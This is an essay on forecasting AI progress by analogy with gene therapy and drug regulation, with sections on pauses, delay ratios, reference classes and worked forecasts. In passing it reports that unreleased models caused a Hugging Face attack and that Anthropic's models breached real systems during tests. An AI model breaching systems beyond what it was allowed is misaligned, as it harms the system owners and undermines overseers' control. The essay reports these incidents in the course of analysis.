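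The American government has come close to supervising AI releases without a formal approval requirement. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and to let officials approve access customer by customer, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). OpenAI has since proposed a formal check on training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI judges its own documents, this check would be closer to review by a hospital's ethics board than by the FDA.

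AI developers can also use a product they have not released. A company with an unapproved gene therapy may give it only to patients in authorized trials, but an AI company can use an unreleased model for its own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal deployment as a separate stage before external deployment, with its own testing and monitoring. The mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis used an unreleased version of Claude.

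So a ban on releases would set back forecast dates for public use much more than those for capability. It might not delay the next model at all if the developer was using the withheld one to help build it. A halt to training would affect both public use and capability. Anthropic warned Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack. An accident involving a model the public never used could therefore lead to a halt in training.

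### Could an accident create a permission system?

A large enough accident might lead governments to regulate AI more like medicine. American drug companies once needed no permission to sell a new drug. In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof of effectiveness and tightened the rules for human trials.

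A bill to reform drug law had been stuck in Congress for years before the 1937 deaths. That precedent suggests the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deserves to be taken more seriously than its current chances of passing justify, because legislators in a hurry often start with an existing bill.

AI accidents might also affect several companies at once. The leukaemia cases led to a broad hold because many trials altered the same kind of cell with the same kind of virus. Leading AI companies also use similar training methods. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. If investigators traced a disaster to reinforcement learning, a government could not easily dismiss it as one company's mistake.

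The incidents of 2026 frightened researchers but did not lead to an American licensing law. A national pause would be harder to enforce than the FDA's hold, because AI developers can work in other countries and anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose weights are public. The United States and China have agreed to share information about AI dangers, but neither has agreed to stop developing AI. The history of drug regulation makes it plausible that a disaster would lead to a permission system, but it doesn't show how large the disaster would have to be.

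### Calculating the expected delay

The expected delay from pauses is the yearly chance of a pause, times its average length, times the years of work remaining. Suppose, for illustration, that a milestone needs between two and eight years of work, with every length in between equally likely. Without pauses, the median date is five years away, and there is a 95% chance of reaching the milestone within 7.7 years.

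The table compares two patterns of pauses with the same expected delay. For simplicity, it applies the risk from five years of work in every case.

| | Short, frequent pauses | Long, rare pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause each year | 80% | 2% |
| Length of a pause | 3 months | 10 years |
| Expected delay | 5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 year | 5 × 0.02 × 10 = 1 year |
| Chance of no pause | 0.03% | 90% |
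| Median date | 6.0 years away | 5.3 years away |
| 95% chance of arrival within | 8.7 years | 15.0 years |

Short pauses delay almost every outcome by about a year. Long pauses are less common: with a 2% chance of one each year, the chance of avoiding them for five years is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Long pauses therefore move the median by only about four months, but they nearly double the time a forecaster must allow to be 95% sure. Adding the expected one-year delay to every date would make the median too late and the late end of the range more than six years too early.

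Both patterns describe a pause that stops all work. If a pause stops half the work at one of four equally productive laboratories for two weeks, the field loses less than two days. A milestone that only one company has to reach may not be delayed at all, because a rival may reach it first.

Frequent pauses could cause a longer delay for OpenAI alone. It halted training twice in about three months. If it stopped all its work for two weeks every three months, it would lose eight weeks a year, and a five-year project would take about 5.9 years. This estimate is pessimistic because most of OpenAI's research continued during the summer pause.

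Forecasters should also avoid counting the same interruption twice. The delay ratios for driverless cars already include any delay from the Uber and Cruise accidents, just as those for gene therapy include the effects of Jesse Gelsinger's death and the 2003 hold. Forecasters who use these ratios should add time only if AI's pauses are likely to be longer or more frequent than the earlier ones.

### A forecast that includes interruptions

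In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the probability of such risks. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They list ten steps needed to reach it by 2043, estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these probabilities together. Five of the ten steps are about avoiding interruptions.

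| Interruption | Chance of avoiding derailment |
|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemics | 90% |
| Severe economic depression | 95% |

They estimate a 5% risk that a severe depression delays AGI beyond 2043. They assume that such a depression happens about once in 200 years, which gives a chance of about 10% over 20 years, and that it would have a 50% chance of causing that delay. A short pause that ended well before 2043 would not count as a derailment, so the pauses of 2026 would hardly affect their figures.

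Multiplying the five chances of avoiding an interruption gives 38%. The other five steps, which cover algorithms, learning speed, running costs, robots, and the supply of chips and power, multiply to only 1.1%, which brings the published forecast to 0.4%. Removing every interruption would raise it only to 1.1%, so the low forecast comes mostly from the technical and industrial steps. For someone who thought those steps had a 50% chance of success, the same interruptions would lower the forecast from 50% to 19%, a much larger drop in absolute terms.

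Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. They defend the method by arguing that each estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. Their 70% for regulation, for instance, applies to a world in which AGI is close and people fear for their jobs, and they expect governments to be much more likely to act then than now. If they are right, the yearly chance of a pause would rise as AI improved, rather than stay constant as in the invented example, and the short pauses of the past would be a poor guide to the risk.

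Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how forecasts change under different policies, rather than combining every risk into one date. A forecaster could give one date assuming no general pause, another assuming a two-year halt to training, and a separate probability for the halt. Readers could later check the date whose condition came true, so they could still spot an error about the technology if an unexpected law had changed the timeline.

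## Do the biotechnology base rates help to forecast AI?

Biotechnology's base rates would have improved some AI forecasts and made others worse. Gene therapy's slow spread suggests increasing the predicted time to routine use by half. That correction would have improved most predictions about driverless cars, radiology and programming, but it would have worsened most recent forecasts of AI capabilities, because the capabilities arrived sooner than predicted.

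### The case for using them

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in detail for comparing AI with earlier technologies. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to transform the economy over decades, because products, habits and laws change more slowly than AI methods. Several of their reasons apply equally to gene therapy.

In both gene therapy and AI, early demonstrations make a technology look better than it is. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. The 1990 gene therapy trial had a similar flaw, since both girls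 were also receiving the missing enzyme.

Reliability also comes late. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through practice too, but developers needed more than two decades to make them reliable because they could test the cars in harder conditions only as fast as safety allowed.

Institutions then have to adapt. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organized and hired workers. Similarly, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

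Another argument is that promoters gain from predicting early dates. The scientists who promised gene therapy ran laboratories and companies that needed money, and so do the people who now promise powerful AI. But we can't infer from this how much to correct a forecast, and Anthropic's revenue projection was too low.

In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not expect AI progress to stall. They think its effects will be gradual even if AI learns to improve itself, because many obstacles lie outside the technology. For example, American air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

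They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, which makes the view hard to test in the short term. However, a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly revise his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That period is nearly over, but people would need to agree on what "fairly general-purpose" means before they could judge the result.

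### The case against

AI developers can work much faster than gene therapy developers. A company that finds a fault in a vector may need new animal studies and another trial, while an AI company can correct its software and send the new version to every user within days. An extra copy of the software costs almost nothing, whereas each Casgevy patient needs a separate batch of cells. Most uses of AI also don't need a regulator's approval.

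AI may also speed up its own development, which is the central argument of the *AI 2027* group. The group's forecasters track a milestone they call the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* linked this milestone to AI that makes programmers 20 times as fast. Daniel Kokotajlo starts from a factor of 2, so the part of the factor above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. At his doubling time of five months, those 4.2 doublings take 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Gene therapy has had no comparable feedback, because a successful vector does not design the next one, though researchers can reuse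 it.

The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his own median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project.

In August the group estimated that AI was advancing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. That corresponds to a delay ratio of 1.1 to 1.4, well below the 2.4 for the late-1980s expectations of gene therapy. But the forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on which measures they include. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown as they expected, according to one survey.

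An earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, had similar strengths and weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says the 2021 scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider its technical predictions remarkably accurate, but say it was mostly wrong about the direction of social effects, and Kokotajlo has conceded that error. The scenario was therefore more accurate about capabilities than about their consequences, which is much the same division that the delay ratios show.

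*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and AI could still not belong with past technologies. This is fair, since slow adoption in 2026 is compatible with either view. The two sides disagree most about what happens next, particularly whether more capable AI will remove the obstacles to its own use.

### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

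Dario Amodei takes an intermediate position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026.

Yet he expects it to speed up biology only about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data are often poor, living things are complicated, and trials have to meet legal requirements. He thinks very capable AI would gradually find ways around some of these limits, for example by developing laboratory models that replace animal experiments.

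Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, since researchers need large studies to detect a small benefit. He notes that regulators approved Covid-19 vaccines in nine months, and says that about a year per drug would fit his forecast. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients and follow them. AI also needs data from human trials to learn which drugs are better.

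Gene therapy's record partly supports Amodei, since many gene therapies have large effects and the successful ones have got through trials faster than the typical drug. But even the successful ones took about seven years, much longer than one year.

The record is harder to reconcile with another of his claims, that medicines are generally "successfully deployed and used" once someone has developed them. Glybera had one paying patient, and about one in 300 eligible people has received Casgevy. An AI that invented ten more treatments like Casgevy would not by itself provide the transplant centres or money needed to deliver them.

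### Choosing a comparison to suit the conclusion

Anyone can make AI look slow by comparing it with gene therapy, or fast by comparing it with smartphone apps. Forecasters call an argument over which comparison to use "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's example with a new one.

In *Multitudinous outside views*, the forecaster David Manheim argues that people choose a reference class using a theory of what matters, so a reference class cannot replace such a theory. His example is forecasting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. The life expectancy of North Korean men was 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small nuclear states are another possible reference class, but hardly any exist. For AI, he suggests, one forecaster might choose overhyped technologies and another the evolution of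 intelligence.

His solution is to consult several classes. This makes it harder to get a desired answer by picking one example, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each class. Readers of his essay suggested giving less weight to classes that fit poorly or largely repeat another's evidence. One added that the forecast should be less certain when many other classes would have been just as reasonable.

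A second safeguard is to check whether the new case resembles the past cases about as closely as they resemble one another. An AI-designed drug easily passes this check against other drugs because it goes through the same trials. A score on a mathematics test has almost nothing in common with a gene therapy approval. Robotaxis are somewhere in between, since they need permits and can kill people, but they run on software that a company can revise quickly.

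Forecasters can choose an intuition or a theory to suit their conclusion, just as they can choose a reference class, so abandoning reference classes would not solve the problem. We can at least test a reference class by applying it to old forecasts. A good theory can still improve a forecast a lot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that Allyn-Feuer predicted in 2016 that highly automated cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, because drivers meet too many unusual situations. He was mostly right, though Waymo had by then opened a small driverless service in Phoenix.

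### Testing the correction

The test is whether multiplying each AI forecast's predicted wait by a biotechnology delay ratio brings it closer to the actual wait. All the figures in this part are new calculations.

The median ratio for all 13 biotechnology forecasts was 0.85 or 1.04, depending on which event counted as success. Multiplying a ten-year forecast by 1.04 adds about five months, far too little to correct errors as large as those in the AI record. The table therefore uses 1.5, the rough minimum for routine use based on gene therapy's record.

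Multiplying forecast times by 1.5 improves Waymo's forecast of a million trips a day. The company expected to get there in five years, and the actual wait is already at least 1.8 times that. It is at least 1.2 times the corrected forecast of seven and a half years. The same correction makes Anthropic's most optimistic revenue projection worse. Anthropic reached in 20 months a revenue level that was projected to take 35, so the projection was already too long by a factor of 1.75, and the correction raises that to 2.6.

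The typical error in the table is the geometric mean of these factors, each calculated by dividing the longer wait by the shorter, so a perfect forecast scores 1. The strict and easy tests are the same as in the earlier table of deployment forecasts.

| Forecasts | Number | Typical error before | Typical error after | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, all | 7 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2 |
| Capability, since 2021 | 5 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 1 |
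| Deployment, strict tests | 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 7 |
| Deployment, easy tests | 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 5 |
| Deployment, strict, without driverless cars | 6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Deployment, strict, users and revenue only | 3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0 |

The correction makes five of the seven capability forecasts less accurate. It greatly improves Simon and Newell's 1958 chess prediction and slightly improves Hassabis's forecast about a Millennium problem. The median error still falls from 3.9 to 2.6, but only because the chess prediction is the middle value both before and after the correction.

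Shortening the capability forecasts works no better overall. The gene therapy forecasts had a median ratio of about 0.4 when success meant a lasting benefit in trials, the nearest equivalent of a capability. Multiplying the capability forecasts by 0.4 reduces the typical error since 2021 from 4.0 to 3.1, but raises it for all seven forecasts from 3.3 to 3.6. The two fields' forecasts are also hard to compare, because the gene therapy forecasters predicted usable treatments and the AI forecasters mostly predicted test results.

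For deployment, the correction helps on the strict tests and makes little difference on the easy ones. Five forecasts have not yet come true on the strict tests, so the table uses their minimum ratios. All five are already past their corrected dates, so the correction will have helped however late they turn out to be.

The improvement is still weak evidence that the biotechnology base rates help to forecast AI. If a coin toss decided whether each forecast improved, seven or more of the ten would improve about 17% of the time. Four of the seven improved forecasts are also about driverless cars, and excluding the forecasts about cars almost eliminates the gain.

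The correction makes the forecasts of users and revenue worse and improves the other seven on the strict tests, as the earlier ratios suggested. But we divided the forecasts into these groups after seeing the results, so the pattern needs testing on new forecasts.

AI's own record is probably a better source of corrections for AI forecasts than biotechnology's, because past AI forecasts resemble new ones much more closely than gene therapy forecasts do. The median delay ratio for AI deployment on the strict tests is at least 1.9. Biotechnology mainly adds independent evidence that routine use tends to come later than a proof of concept suggests.

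### A procedure for new forecasts

A forecaster should first name a single milestone and write a resolution criterion that a stranger could apply. They should then choose at least two reference classes, before calculating what each implies, and weight each by how closely it fits and how much independent evidence it adds.

The range should then be wider than the calculation suggests. AI deployment forecasts have typically been wrong by a factor of about two, so a median four years away needs a range of at least two to eight years. Capability forecasts have typically been wrong by a factor of three to four, which gives the same median a range from about one year to more than twelve.

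Finally, the forecaster should decide in advance which evidence would change the forecast, and when to look for it. Sarma and colleagues recommend reconsidering long timelines if, for example, AI completes software projects that take several weeks or automates more than half of AI research.

The two examples below follow these steps. Their weights and final probabilities are judgements, intended mainly to show the method.

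### Example: the first AI-designed drug

The milestone is the first FDA approval of an AI-designed drug, and its date depends heavily on how "AI-designed" is defined. The leading candidate is zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis treatment. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so people dispute whether the drug counts.

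A broad criterion would include any new molecule that machine learning helped to design. The FDA is already reviewing one such molecule, zasocitinib, and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). About 92% of all drugs that reach this stage eventually win approval, as did every gene therapy in the later NEWDIGS analysis. Because zasocitinib is not a gene therapy, the general rate gets 80% of the weight and the gene therapy rate 20%, which gives a 94% chance of eventual approval.

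The 92% is the chance of eventual approval, and the FDA sometimes asks for more work first. A forecast of about 85% for approval by the end of 2027 allows for that delay. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, reports that the drug also beat a rival treatment in a direct comparison. That is encouraging, but the 92% already reflects that most drugs under review have done well in trials.

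A strict criterion would require an AI system to have proposed the molecule itself. Rentosertib, Insilico's lung treatment, would then be a leading candidate. A drug entering phase 3 has about a 51% chance of approval (0.55 × 0.92). Four AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 2 in the 2024 count. If only two of them meet the strict criterion and remain in development, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.49², or about 76%.

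Drugs approved in 2025 spent a median of 10 years in trials, and successful gene therapies spent 6.9. Weighting these three to one gives 9.2 years. Rentosertib entered trials in about 2022, so this implies approval in about 2031 if it succeeds. The overall median should be somewhat later because all the leading candidates may fail. A reasonable forecast is a 15% chance by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2038.

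The FDA's decision on zasocitinib in March should hardly affect the strict forecast, because it is weak evidence about molecules that an AI proposed. A good phase 3 result for one strict candidate would matter much more, raising that drug's chance from 51% to about 92%.

Biotechnology's base rates are most useful in this example, because an AI-designed drug is still a drug.

### Example: programming

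For office work, one example is the routine use of AI agents in programming. The criterion is that GitHub reports a calendar month in which AI agents opened at least 90% of pull requests. Their share was 17% in March 2026 and just over 40% in September.

This criterion is easy to check, but agents can open thousands of trivial pull requests that nobody accepts, and GitHub's users include hobbyists as well as companies. It also differs from the Automated Coder milestone, which concerns only what the leading AI company could do without its engineers.

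Four kinds of evidence suggest very different dates for when AI will do nearly all coding. On GitHub, the odds that an agent opened a given pull request rose from about 1:5 to 2:3 in six months. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will open 90% of pull requests by autumn 2027. At Google, the odds that AI had written a given piece of new code took about a year to triple before autumn 2025. At that slower rate, agents would reach 90% on GitHub in early 2029. In spring 2025, Kevin Scott forecast that AI would write 95% of code within five years, and lengthening his forecast by half moves the date to autumn 2032. Electricity took decades to spread, which suggests an even later date.

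| Evidence | Suggested date | Weight | Chance by end of 2028 | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's recent trend | Autumn 2027 | 45% | 75% | 85% |
| Google's earlier, slower growth | Early 2029 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Scott's forecast, lengthened by half | Autumn 2032 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Electricity | 2040s or later | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | | 51% | 66% |

The GitHub trend gets the most weight because it measures the milestone directly, but it gets no more than half because it rests on only two figures. The biotechnology base rates affect the forecast only through the third row. Removing that row and dividing its weight proportionally among the others would raise the chance for 2028 from 51% to about 58%.

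The averages are probably still too confident, since all four rows could be misleading. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters behind the *Q2.5* update, faced the same problem with the group's model. He reduced its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. A similar adjustment here gives about 45% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2030. Both figures assume no long, general halt to AI.

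The release of GitHub's figure for March 2027 would be a good time to update the forecast. The recent trend implies about 68%, and slower growth about 54%. If the figure is 54%, and the forecaster considers that result four times as likely under slow growth as under the recent trend, the weight on the recent trend would fall from 45% to about 22%, and the weight on slow growth would rise from 25% to about 48%, with the other two weights unchanged. The weighted chance for 2028 would then fall from 51% to 45%, before any allowance for overconfidence.
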